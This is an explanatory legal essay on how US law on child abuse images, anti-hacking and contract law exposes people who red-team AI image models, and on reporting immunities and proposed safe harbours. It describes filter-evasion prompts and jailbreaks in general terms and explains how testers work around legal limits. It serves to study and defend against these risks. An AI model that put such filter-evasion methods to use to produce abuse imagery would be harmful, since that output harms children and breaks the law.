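# Legal safe harbours for people who elicit, hold and report dangerous AI outputs

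## How testing an AI model can break the law

Red-teaming means testing an AI model by acting as a hostile or careless user would, to find out what harmful output it will produce. The term comes from computer security, where a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own systems. Its meaning in AI is looser, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for tests for many kinds of flaw, including tests by outsiders who may not have the AI company's consent.

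Some of the output that testers look for is illegal to make, keep or send. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means sexual images of children, whether real, altered or wholly generated, to the extent the relevant law covers them. Testing a model for CSAM can put the tester in much the same legal position as an offender. Dual-use information, such as pathogen data or software exploits, has both legitimate and seriously harmful uses, and it raises a milder version of the problem. Governments and companies have responded with safe harbours, which are rules or promises that remove or reduce legal risk for people who meet stated conditions. The persistent concern is that an offender could pose as a tester to gain this protection.

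### Why a test may have to produce the output

Engineers usually check a model for a harmful ability by prompting it to show that ability and inferring from the outputs what it can do. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) calls this method generative evaluation.

Checking the training data is a poor substitute for testing the model, because image models can combine attributes that never appear together in their training images. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a harmless pair of attributes, training models on photographs of people with black hair and photographs of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. When steered towards one attribute and then the other, a model trained on 4,000 black-haired faces and only 64 faces in glasses produced the combination 9% of the time. With 250 faces in glasses, the rate rose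 to 27%. A similar run with blonde hair and no such steering produced the combination in about 1.5% of images, even with 1,000 pictures of glasses. So a developer can remove most images of one attribute and still not know what the model will produce for someone who steers it. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports a more closely related case from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. She said her team filtered out about 94% of the images of children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses.

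Developers have lawful alternatives. Kale and colleagues report that some test proxy concepts, as in the glasses experiments, while others avoid the subject altogether. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from an industry body for child safety, acknowledges that legal limits restrict what such tests can reveal but says the tests still give useful information about weak safeguards.

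Suriyakumar and colleagues went further and built a test that generates no images. They feed random noise into an image model and record its internal activity. The method identified adaptors (small add-on files that specialise a model) made for CSAM with 100% accuracy, according to an MIT press release carried by WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* (2026). But it was designed to detect only whether someone trained the adaptor directly on such material. It does not cover harmful abilities that arise from combining adaptors or merging models. Nor was it built to find out whether a cunning prompt can make an ordinary model produce harmful output, so testers still have to try the prompt.

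### One test in four steps

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an image model will produce sexual images of children despite its filters. The test runs like this:

1. The prompt. The tester sends the model a request designed to get past the filters. In law this is attempting to make the image if the model refuses, and making it if the model complies.
2. The log. The testing software saves the output. The tester, and perhaps the employer, now possesses it.
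3. The copy. The tester sends the output to a colleague for a second opinion. That is distribution, and the colleague now possesses the image too.
4. The report. The tester tells the developer and an authority what happened. Reporting may be lawful or even compulsory, but attaching the image can be a further act of distribution.

A prompt may still be illegal if the model refuses it. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe an attempt to generate CSAM as unlawful in the United States and elsewhere "regardless of intent or success". On a hosted service, the provider (the company that runs the service or model) also receives the prompt, and may report the tester before the tester reports anything. Techdirt wrote in July 2026 that police had arrested several ordinary users for making CSAM with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in some cases after reports from the social network X. A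 tester's prompts would look much the same to the provider.

The log creates a legal problem even when the tester never wanted an illegal image. The Tech Coalition warns that lawful tests can unexpectedly produce reportable content and advises companies to settle their procedures beforehand. In the United States, the reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The Tech Coalition has written a template for these reports that makes clear that the image came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim of the usual sort. This helps NCMEC and the police sort their caseload, but it doesn't make the earlier steps lawful, and a careful report also documents the prompt, the log and the copy.

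Very few people can lawfully do everything involved in testing whether a model produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Kale and colleagues' summary, which focuses mainly on American law, reporting hotlines such as NCMEC can lawfully hold CSAM and train detection tools on it, but can't generate it. Only law enforcement can lawfully do all three, and it may lack the money or technical skill to test models.

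### Four kinds of law

The strictest offences are possession offences, which make it a crime to knowingly have forbidden material, usually whatever the holder's motive. Related offences cover making and sending it. Because these offences depend on the material itself, it makes little difference that the tester used their own computer, paid for the model and had the developer's permission. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they cover the prompt, the log and any copies.

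Laws on computer access and circumvention depend on how the tester gained access, so they can apply even if the output is harmless. The main American examples are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, is similar enough to lock-breaking to worry researchers. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked the US Copyright Office to confirm that such methods do not violate section 1201, and it welcomed the answer, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. In the four-step test, these laws apply mainly to the prompt.

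Controls on dual-use information tend to apply at a later step. If the model in the example wrote attack code instead of drawing a picture, the prompt and the log would often be lawful. Kale and colleagues point out that examples of AI-written malware are legal to develop and train on, and leading laboratories collect them. The copy is riskier, because export and weapons controls can depend on who receives the information and in which country. Some terrorism laws are harsher and treat certain documents more like abuse images.

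Testing a model can also breach a contract. A company's usage policy lists forbidden uses of its models, usually including many that are legal. Its terms of service make breaking that policy a breach of contract, for which the company can close the account or sue. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies barred independent tests of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. They also describe researchers choosing milder subjects, such as text instead of images, to avoid trouble. That observation rests on informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

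One test can fall under several of these laws, and permission under one does not protect the tester under another. A developer that waives its own terms of service, for example, cannot waive the criminal law.

### Why a good motive is usually no defence

Criminal lawyers distinguish intent from motive. Intent concerns the act: the tester meant to send the prompt and knew what the log contained. Motive is the reason for it, such as wanting to repair a filter. New York State Unified Court System's *4.38 Motive to Commit Offense*, a guide for that state's courts, defines motive as "the reason why a person chooses to engage in criminal conduct" and permits a guilty verdict even if nobody has proved one. (When computer scientists write that CSAM is illegal regardless of intent, they mostly mean regardless of motive.)

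Many possession offences require only that the person knew what they had. A tester who asks for something innocent and receives an abuse image has not knowingly made it. But a tester who has looked at the image and left it in the log can no longer claim ignorance, and cannot rely on a protective purpose instead.

In the 1990s, prosecutors charged the American journalist Lawrence Matthews with fifteen counts for trading child abuse images online, which he said he did for a freelance story. He had earlier made a radio series about such images and passed information to the FBI. The FBI documented about 160 images that he had sent or received. At the prosecutors' request, the judge barred all evidence of his journalistic motive from the jury. Matthews pleaded guilty to two counts on terms that let him appeal. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), the Fourth Circuit ruled against him, holding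 that the statute had no exception for journalism and that the constitutional protection of free speech did not supply one. His supporters had argued that a jury should at least hear his reasons. The court saw the appeal of this argument but said that a defendant may present only a defence that the law recognises. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that he went to prison for an 18-month term.

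Matthews was not an ideal test case, because agents who searched his home found no notes on the subject and the sentencing judge was not persuaded that research was his only purpose. But the ruling did not depend on those doubts, and it would have been the same for a reporter with complete notes.

Whether it applies to AI testing is less certain, because the images showed real children and the court reasoned from the harm to them. YAC News' *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media* (2026) reports that a US appeals court has since held that the constitution protects possession of AI-generated images in which no real child appears, although the judges urged the Supreme Court to change the law. This offers testers limited protection, because the reported holding concerns possession, which in a test covers only keeping the log, and some tests involve altering photographs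 of real people.

Motive matters when the definition of an offence includes a purpose, such as sharing instructions in order to help an attacker, because the prosecution then has to prove that purpose. Motive can also influence whether a prosecutor brings charges and what sentence a judge imposes, but those decisions come too late to reassure someone deciding whether to run a test.

### Forms of protection

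Safe harbours differ mainly in how much of the risk they leave with the tester.

| Form | How it works | What the tester still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to the offence | The conduct falls outside the crime | Misjudging where the exception ends |
| Affirmative defence | The accused must raise it, and usually prove it, after being charged | Arrest, trial and failing to prove it |
| Immunity | It bars a lawsuit or prosecution when its conditions are met | A dispute over the conditions |
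| Prior authorisation | A government approves the tester in advance | Refusal, delay, or straying outside the approval |
| Non-prosecution policy | A prosecutor publishes a statement that certain conduct will not lead to charges | Withdrawal of the policy, other prosecutors, private lawsuits |
| Contractual promise | A company undertakes not to sue testers or close their accounts | The whole of the criminal law |

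An honest tester may have to go through a prosecution before an affirmative defence helps. The defence also makes it harder for an offender to pass as a tester, because he has to produce the evidence. An exception or an immunity reassures testers more, but offenders can exploit one that is loosely written. Under prior authorisation, officials try to distinguish testers from offenders before any testing begins. An authorised tester is a person or body that a government has approved in advance to carry out otherwise unlawful tests. The United Kingdom based its 2026 testing defence on this idea.

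The government can issue and cancel non-prosecution policies quickly. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that a similar letter could cover tests for CSAM, but that a later administration could rescind it at any time. An exemption from one law also may not protect testers from another. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state law on possessing CSAM, but federal law still applies there.

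Most of these protections depend on good faith, which broadly means acting to protect others and in a way designed to avoid harm, though each law or policy defines it differently. The 2022 policy, for instance, requires researchers to use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety, which nobody can fully check until after the test.

### Who is exposed

Company testers worry about legal risk even though they have lawyers and procedures. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which draws on 52 interviews, found that this risk was hindering tests for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, a child-protection charity that builds detection tools, told Mithani that staff there would do more of this testing themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky. According to Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red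 Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, AI companies often send the work to contractors in developing countries. Those workers may be in a worse position, because they may have to answer to their own country's criminal law as well as the client's instructions.

Independent researchers have no employer to defend them and usually no agreement with the developer. Publishing a model can be enough to put them at legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, finds that researchers, developers and company representatives could face liability for abuse images that users generate. Pfefferkorn has suggested limiting any immunity to a company's employees and contractors, to keep impostors from claiming it. Independent researchers and journalists would then still have no immunity.

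Victims may face some of the same legal risks as testers, even if they have never used a model. Someone who finds a generated sexual image of themselves as a child may break the law by saving it as evidence and sending it to a friend or a reporter. Employees who report dangerous outputs may breach a confidentiality agreement by taking a log out of the building. If the log contains an abuse image, giving it to a journalist or an outside expert may also be a crime.

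## US law on child abuse images has no exception for testing

The four main US federal statutes against child abuse images are sections 2251, 2252, 2252A and 1466A of Title 18, the federal criminal code. None has an exception for research or testing. All four predate modern image generators and apply unevenly to generated images, so a tester's legal risk depends a good deal on what the model happens to produce.

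### Which generated images are illegal

Sections 2251 and 2252 concern real children. Section 2251 punishes anyone who uses, persuades or coerces a minor to take part in sexually explicit conduct in order to make an image of it. Section 2252 covers people who send, receive or possess the resulting images. Someone who types a prompt and gets a picture of an invented child has not used a minor in this way. These two statutes are mainly a risk for testers who handle real abuse images, for instance while checking a training set.

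Section 2252A reaches further. It covers "child pornography", the older legal term for CSAM, which section 2256(8) defines in three parts. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, works out how each part applies to AI:

- Images whose production involved a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Pfefferkorn thinks this includes output from a model that someone trained on photographs of abuse.
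- Computer-generated images that an ordinary viewer would take for a real minor engaging in such conduct.
- Images that someone created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in it. Lawyers call these morphed images.

Section 1466A, by contrast, is an obscenity law. The official text on GovInfo, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers visual depictions of any kind, including cartoons and sculptures, and the child need not exist. For most purposes the image must be obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

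| Generated image | Section 2252A | Section 1466A | Constitutional protection, on Pfefferkorn's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks real, but no real child is involved | Covers it | Covers it if obscene | Protected unless obscene |
| Plainly artificial, such as a cartoon | Does not cover it | Covers it if obscene | Protected unless obscene |
| Shows an identifiable child | Covers it | Covers it if obscene | None, in most federal appeals courts |
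| Comes from a model trained on real abuse images | Probably covers it | Covers it if obscene | Probably none |

Pfefferkorn expects most, but not all, sexual images of children to count as obscene. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit reversed a conviction over a simple drawing of an adolescent girl because it did not find the drawing patently offensive. A tester might argue that an image made for research has scientific value. That argument is untested, and its obvious weakness is that the *Miller* test applies to the work itself, whereas the value of a red-teaming project lies in learning that the model would produce the image.

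Section 2252A seems to make it a crime merely to possess morphed images. The possession offence applies to "child pornography" in general, a term that includes morphed images, and in *United States v. Mecham* (2020) the Fifth Circuit upheld a conviction for possessing them. Pfefferkorn reads the section as punishing only people who distribute morphed images or make them in order to distribute them, but a tester would be unwise to rely on that reading.

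### Penalties and refused prompts

Under section 2252A, as published on the US government's GovInfo site, sending or receiving an image carries five to twenty years in prison for a first offence. Possession carries up to ten years with no minimum, or up to twenty if the child is prepubescent or under 12. An earlier conviction for a sexual offence of this kind raises the range for sending or receiving to between fifteen and forty years.

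Section 1466A applies the same penalties and adds production to the more serious group. Generating an obscene image therefore carries a minimum sentence of five years, while there is no minimum for keeping one. This is a problem for testers because the purpose of the test is to generate the image, and keeping it is often incidental.

Prosecutors have seldom used section 1466A. Pfefferkorn searched a legal database in December 2023 and found 138 court decisions that cited it, compared with 7,475 for section 2252A. She suggested that prosecutors had avoided it because obscenity is difficult to prove, but that they might use it more if realistic generated images made it even harder to prove that a real child was involved.

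Both statutes punish an attempt as severely as the completed crime. Federal attempt law generally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. A prompt designed to get past a model's filters looks like a substantial step. Intention is more arguable, because a tester might sincerely hope that the model refuses, and might say that the aim was to learn something rather than to obtain an image. But a court could well find intention anyway, since the tester chose the prompt for its chance of working and meant the image to exist if it did.

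The fact that no image existed is unlikely to help a tester's defence. Justia's *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes a man who asked an undercover agent for sexual images of the agent's eight-year-old daughter and tried to open links that supposedly contained them. The daughter was fictitious and the links were fakes that recorded his attempts. A grand jury still indicted him for attempted sexual exploitation of a child. His purpose was unlike a tester's, so the case shows only that an attempt charge is possible without a real child or image.

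Section 2252A also makes it a crime to solicit material in a way that reflects a belief that it is an obscene image of a minor. A prosecutor could argue that prompting an online image generator is solicitation. The argument would be strained, since the provision seems meant for requests to other people, but the offence carries the same five-year minimum sentence and does not require any image to exist.

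### What the Constitution protects

The US Supreme Court has used the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, to limit how the government can regulate sexual images. These limits come from a few cases, some more protective of speech than others.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) held that a state may regulate obscenity broadly but may not punish someone merely for possessing it in the privacy of their home. *New York v. Ferber* (1982) placed sexual images of real children outside constitutional protection, whether or not they are obscene, because making them abuses a child and circulating them adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) applied that reasoning to possession at home. The Court found that Ohio's aim of destroying a market that exploited children was a better reason for a ban than Georgia's aim of protecting viewers' minds from obscenity.

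Congress extended the definition of child pornography in 1996 to computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck this part down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It reasoned that *Ferber* did not apply because such images record no crime and their production has no victim. The Court also rejected the argument that the government needed to ban artificial images because they made it harder to prosecute people over real ones.

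Congress replied in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which changed "appears to be" to "indistinguishable from". The Act also created section 1466A to give prosecutors an obscenity charge they could use if the new definition failed too. Pfefferkorn doubts that the new wording differs meaningfully from the old. When she wrote in 2024, no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional, possibly because computer-generated images had not been realistic enough to meet the definition.

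Section 2252A gives defendants an affirmative defence to most charges if nobody used an actual minor to produce the image, so they can rely on the distinction between real and artificial children without winning a constitutional argument. They must tell the court at least 14 days before trial that they will use the defence, and it doesn't cover morphed images. Section 1466A has no equivalent. Testers may find the defence hard to prove, because someone who tests another company's model rarely knows what it was trained on. If Pfefferkorn is right about models trained on abuse photographs, the tester may not know which law the output violates.

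### United States v. Anderegg

Courts rarely had to apply these rules to modern image generators before Steven Anderegg was prosecuted in Wisconsin. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, recounts the government's allegations. In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC's CyberTipline for sending apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg, who described himself on his résumé as a software engineer with a background in AI. The government alleges that he ran the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and made hundreds of sexual images of young children. It concedes that the images in the charges do not show any real child.

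Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images. They also charged him with transferring obscene material to a minor under 16. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal.

The court considered the question in two stages, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints at length. It first asked whether *Stanley* covered Anderegg's situation. The government said it did not, because his computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed them too. The government also argued that *Stanley* should cover only images of adults, but the judges thought the earlier ruling had depended on where the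 material was, not on what it showed.

The Seventh Circuit then considered whether the government had a strong enough reason to override *Stanley*, as Ohio had in *Osborne*. The government offered four reasons: offenders could use generated images to groom children, the images could make abuse seem normal, a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and real images were becoming hard to tell from generated ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four in 2002. It had still allowed the government to try to show a stronger, more direct connection between artificial images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had mostly repeated its old arguments. Better evidence might therefore produce a different result, even without a change in the law.

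The judges were uncomfortable with this outcome. Two of the three wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for further guidance in a suitable case, noting that several justices had worried in 2002 that technology could make real abuse images impossible to prosecute. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, November 2026) also called for the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

The ruling protects only possession in the home, and a company's testers usually keep their logs at work or on rented servers. The production and distribution charges against Anderegg remain, so he may have had a constitutional right to keep images that were illegal to make. Someone who uses an online generator also receives the image over the internet, and courts have been less willing to protect receipt. Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports that the Eighth Circuit rejected a challenge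 to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children in them are real or fictional.

The case also shows why legislators hesitate to write an exception for testers. Anderegg had the kind of professional background a tester might have and used ordinary tools, so a loosely worded research exception might have given him an argument against the production charge. The main difference between him and a tester is that he allegedly sent the images to a child.

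### The defence for fewer than three images

Federal law does make some allowance for people who come across abuse images and get rid of them. Until 1998 the possession offence in section 2252 required at least three items. Congress then reduced the number to one and added an affirmative defence for people with fewer than three. Sections 2252A and 1466A contain similar defences. The defendant must show all of the following:

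1. They possessed fewer than three images. Section 2252 counts "matters" that contain images, according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), so there a single magazine or disk might count once.
2. They acted promptly and in good faith.
3. They did not keep any image or let anyone except a law enforcement agency see one.
4. They either took reasonable steps to destroy each image, or reported the matter to a law enforcement agency and gave it access to each image.

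This defence suits an office worker who accidentally opens an attachment containing an illegal image. It might also protect a tester whose unrelated test unexpectedly produces one such image, at least against a charge of possession.

A systematic test is likely to fail the first condition because it sends many prompts. Suppose a model produces an illegal image for 1% of hostile prompts and a tester sends 1,000 of them. The tester should expect ten illegal images, and the chance of getting fewer than three is about 0.3%. The tester would probably stay within the limit only if the model were very safe, which the tester cannot know before running the test.

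If the tester stopped at the second image, they would know that the model can fail, but little about how often. If the second image came on the 200th prompt, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1% and 2.8%. A developer could not use this result to tell whether a new filter had helped, because a second round of testing would probably give an overlapping range. The second round would also produce more images, and it isn't clear that deleting the first two would reset the count.

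Under the third condition, a test is of little use to anyone but the tester. The tester may not keep the image as evidence, ask a colleague whether the person in it looks under 18, or show it to the engineers who have to fix the model. The tester could keep written notes, but nobody could check them against the image.

Even a tester who met every condition would have a defence only to possession. The defence does not cover producing, receiving or distributing an image, or attempting any of these. A prosecutor who thought it might succeed could charge the tester for prompting the model instead of for keeping the output. Companies that report images they find on their services have separate legal protection, but it is tied to their reporting duties and was not written for red-teaming.

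### Two people with respectable reasons

Lawrence Matthews, the journalist whose case showed that a reporting purpose is no defence, was sentenced to 18 months under a version of section 2252 that set no minimum for a first offence of sending or receiving images. Congress added the five-year minimum in 2003. A judge would now generally have to impose at least five years on a journalist convicted of the same offence, even if the judge believed the journalist's explanation.

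Dean Boland's purpose was easier to verify. Boland, an Ohio lawyer and technology expert, testified for defendants in child pornography cases in 2004. He wanted to show courts how hard it was to tell a genuine image from a doctored one, so he altered stock photographs of two young girls to make the girls appear to be taking part in sexual acts. He presented the images as exhibits in open court and explained how he had made them.

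Federal prosecutors nevertheless investigated Boland. In 2007 he avoided charges by signing an agreement in which he admitted breaking the law and promised to apologise publicly. The girls' families then sued him under provisions that let victims of these crimes recover damages. The trial judge at first ruled for Boland, reasoning that the law did not apply to an expert preparing evidence. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2011, finding no such exemption in the statute. The judge then awarded each girl the statutory minimum of $150,000, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the $300,000 total in *Doe v. Boland* (2012).

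Boland argued that the First Amendment protected his exhibits. The court disagreed, and Pfefferkorn counts the decision among several that deny constitutional protection to morphed images because they injure the reputation and privacy of the child shown. The court also thought he could have made his point by combining two innocent pictures into a third innocent one, or by using images of adults or of children who did not exist.

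That advice is only partly useful to an AI tester. Combining innocent pictures resembles the proxy tests that developers already run. But using an invented child somewhat changes a test of whether a model will undress a photograph of a real one, and a sufficiently explicit image of an invented child may violate section 1466A. *Boland* does establish that a tester has to consider private lawsuits as well as prosecution. Anyone harmed by a violation of section 2252A or 1466A can sue for compensation, punitive damages and legal fees, even if prosecutors decide not to bring charges.

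### What the risk does to testing

Matthews and Boland were not testing AI models, so the best evidence that the law affects testing is the 2025 interview study from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. It found that legal risk was holding back CSAM tests at mainstream AI companies, though a company's lawyers might reasonably doubt that any prosecutor would charge a careful red team. The study's 52 interviewees were victims and people from schools, online platforms, law enforcement and legislatures. It also analysed documents from four public school districts and classified state laws on AI-generated abuse images.

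Much of the study concerns schools and "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Its finding about testing is good evidence of how people in the industry see their position, but it does not measure how many tests companies abandoned or how many unsafe models were released as a result. Companies might also use legal risk as an excuse to avoid work they didn't want to do.

The last possibility is hard to check from outside. Mithani found that few companies discuss such tests publicly, perhaps because they fear the legal consequences. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site CivitAI committed in 2024 to child-safety principles from the charity Thorn, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM, although federal law does not clearly let companies carry out such tests in full. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation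 material, but the company did not explain in detail how.

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work with one hand tied behind their backs while offenders do not. She favours a narrow federal safe harbour.

### How testers work around the law

The most common workaround is to test separately for the abilities a model would combine to make such images. According to Mithani, Thorn reasons that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can also draw sexual images of children. A tester can check both abilities without asking for anything illegal.

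Testing separately whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults gives a useful warning about the model but little information about its safeguards. Many general-purpose image models can draw children, and those that can also draw nude adults all get the same result, whether their filters block every attempt to combine the two or none. The separate tests also don't show which prompts get through. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, add that red-teaming prompts may not resemble what offenders type, and that there is no public benchmark for checking whether they do.

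A developer might hope to escape the problem by removing one ingredient from the training data. Elissa Redmiles's preliminary result, the child in glasses that a model could still draw after 94% filtering, suggests that this is harder than it sounds. The remaining 6% of a large collection is still a lot of pictures. If a training set began with a million images of children, such a filter would leave 60,000, whereas a few hundred pictures were enough in the experiments with black hair and glasses. (The comparison is rough, since that training set was tiny.)

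Redmiles's result also affects how to interpret the separate tests. A developer has reason to worry if a model can draw both children and nude adults. If a few hundred prompts fail to produce images of children, the model may still have a weak or hard-to-reach ability that a determined user could bring out. Kale and colleagues want formal guarantees about what a partly cleaned model cannot do, but they note that researchers cannot lawfully check such a guarantee exhaustively by generating the images.

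Hash matching avoids generating anything. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and a different file is very unlikely to produce the same string. The Eastern District of Wisconsin's *USA v. Peter Braun* explains that companies such as Microsoft and Google compare the hashes of files on their services with a list of hashes from known abuse images. This can find a known image without a person having to look at it.

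David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this approach in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel selected entries that the dataset's own software had marked as likely unsafe and submitted the links to a hash-matching service. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them with help from child-protection specialists in Canada.

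The audit succeeded, and LAION withdrew the dataset. But hash matching finds only images that have already been catalogued, so the count is a minimum. Hash matching also can't predict what a model will generate, because a new image is not on any list. Kale and colleagues describe a related use, in which platforms keep hashes of models known to produce abuse images, but a small change to the model file defeats an exact match.

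Thiel's findings mean that at least some widely used models probably learned from photographs of real abuse. On Pfefferkorn's analysis, the output of such a model may count as CSAM involving real children even when the child in the picture is invented. A red-teamer who relied on *Free Speech Coalition* could therefore lose that protection because of a training set that somebody else assembled.

The remaining workaround is to rely on an organisation that is legally allowed to hold the material. Thorn's engineers send their detection models to authorised partners for testing on real examples. David Rust-Smith told Mithani that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for the partner's feedback before it can work out why. This arrangement is less useful to developers of image generators, because bodies such as NCMEC cannot lawfully generate new images.

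## US protections for reporting child abuse images

Federal law protects companies that find child abuse images on their services and report them. Since 2024 it has also protected people who report images of themselves as children. Both protections depend on a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and neither mentions testing AI models.

### How a provider reports an image

Section 2258A of Title 18 sets out the procedure:

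1. The provider learns of an apparent offence, perhaps from a user's complaint, a moderator or a hash match. It has no duty to go looking.
2. It reports to the CyberTipline. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* demands this "as soon as reasonably possible" once the provider has actual knowledge of the facts. The report gives the provider's contact details and can include the image.
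3. It preserves what it reported. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a summary of the law, the report itself counts as a request to keep the contents for one year. The provider must store them securely.
4. NCMEC reviews the report and shares it with law enforcement. The police may not hand the images back to the provider.
5. If a law enforcement agency asks the provider to destroy its copy, it must do so permanently.

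The duty covers child abuse images, sex trafficking of children and online enticement. If a provider sees signs that someone is planning or about to commit such a crime, it may report this but doesn't have to.

### What the REPORT Act changed

In May 2024, the U.S. Congress's *REPORT Act* lengthened the preservation period from 90 days to one year, which gives investigators more time to ask for evidence. Providers may keep the material longer if they do so to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. The Act also added trafficking and enticement to the offences that providers must report.

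The maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report has risen from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users and to $600,000 for smaller ones. The maximum for a later failure has risen from $300,000 to $1,000,000 for the larger providers and to $850,000 for the smaller ones.

The Act gave immunity to vendors that NCMEC hires to support its work. A vendor must encrypt the images, limit which employees can access them and undergo an independent security audit every year. It loses its immunity if it is negligent. These terms are a useful precedent for testing because they show that Congress will let a private company handle abuse images if an organisation it trusts has chosen the company and the security rules are specific. But a vendor's immunity comes from supporting NCMEC, which cannot lawfully generate images itself.

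### Why the immunity does not clearly cover a test

The providers' own immunity is in section 2258B. Under the U.S. Code's *18 USC 2258B*, nobody may bring a civil claim or criminal charge against a provider, or its directors, employees or agents, "arising from the performance of the reporting or preservation responsibilities" of that provider. The bar applies in state as well as federal courts, so it is much stronger than a prosecutor's promise. A provider loses it by:

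- engaging in intentional misconduct;
- acting with actual malice;
- recklessly disregarding a substantial risk of causing physical injury, without legal justification;
- acting for a purpose unrelated to its functions under the laws on reporting, preserving and disclosing user data.

In 2024 the REPORT Act changed the wording of these exceptions from "a claim" to "a claim or charge", which makes clear that misconduct also exposes a provider to prosecution.

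Suppose a customer uses a company's image generator to make an abuse image. A moderator sees it, and the company reports it and stores it for a year. The immunity covers the reporting and the storage. If an employee typed the same prompt as a test, the company could report an identical image just as promptly, but a charge of producing it would arise from the prompt rather than from reporting or preserving the image.

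The company would have a weak argument that testing helps it meet its duties, since it has no duty to search for abuse images, let alone to make them. It has a better argument for keeping the log, because once it has reported a test image, it has to preserve the contents of the report, and the 2024 amendment lets it keep them longer to prevent exploitation. So the immunity may well protect a company that stores a test image after reporting it. A prosecutor could still argue that generating images and then reporting them is intentional misconduct, a term that section 2258B doesn't define.

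Staff worry about the remaining risk, as do their companies. Riana Pfefferkorn said in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) that employees "don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs".

Ordinary work on a model can raise a similar problem. Some workers at xAI said they had come across AI-generated CSAM, according to Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. The immunity should apply if such a worker passes an image on for reporting, but labelling it to train the chatbot starts to look like a purpose unrelated to reporting.

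All this assumes that the tester works for a provider, which the law used to define as an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. A company that runs a public chatbot probably qualifies, but a university team that runs a downloaded model on its own computers probably doesn't, so it would lack even the protection for reporting and storage.

### Victims, parents and schools

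The REPORT Act's protection for victims covers anyone "depicted in child pornography as a minor", including an adult who was a child at the time. Nobody may sue or prosecute them over a report to the CyberTipline about those images, even if they attach a copy. The same goes for a representative, which means:

- a parent or legal guardian, if the victim is still under 18;
- a guardian or other person whom a court has appointed;
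- the victim's lawyer;
- a representative of the victim's estate;
- a mandated reporter under a 1990 federal law on child abuse.

The last category comes from a part of the 1990 law that covers only professionals who work on federal land or in federal facilities, so a teacher at an ordinary school may not qualify.

Victims and their representatives also lose their protection if they are negligent, whereas a provider keeps its immunity. They lose it too if they took part in producing the image in violation of section 2251. It is unclear how this would apply to a teenager who took the picture herself and whose boyfriend then spread it.

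The larger gap is that the immunity covers only a report to the CyberTipline. A victim who saves an image as evidence and reports it the same evening has a good argument that the copy was part of the report. The argument weakens if she keeps it for months in case she needs it in court. The immunity does not apply if she sends it to a friend, a journalist or her school, or if a parent sends it to other parents as a warning. Some people in Germany have faced prosecution for sending such warnings.

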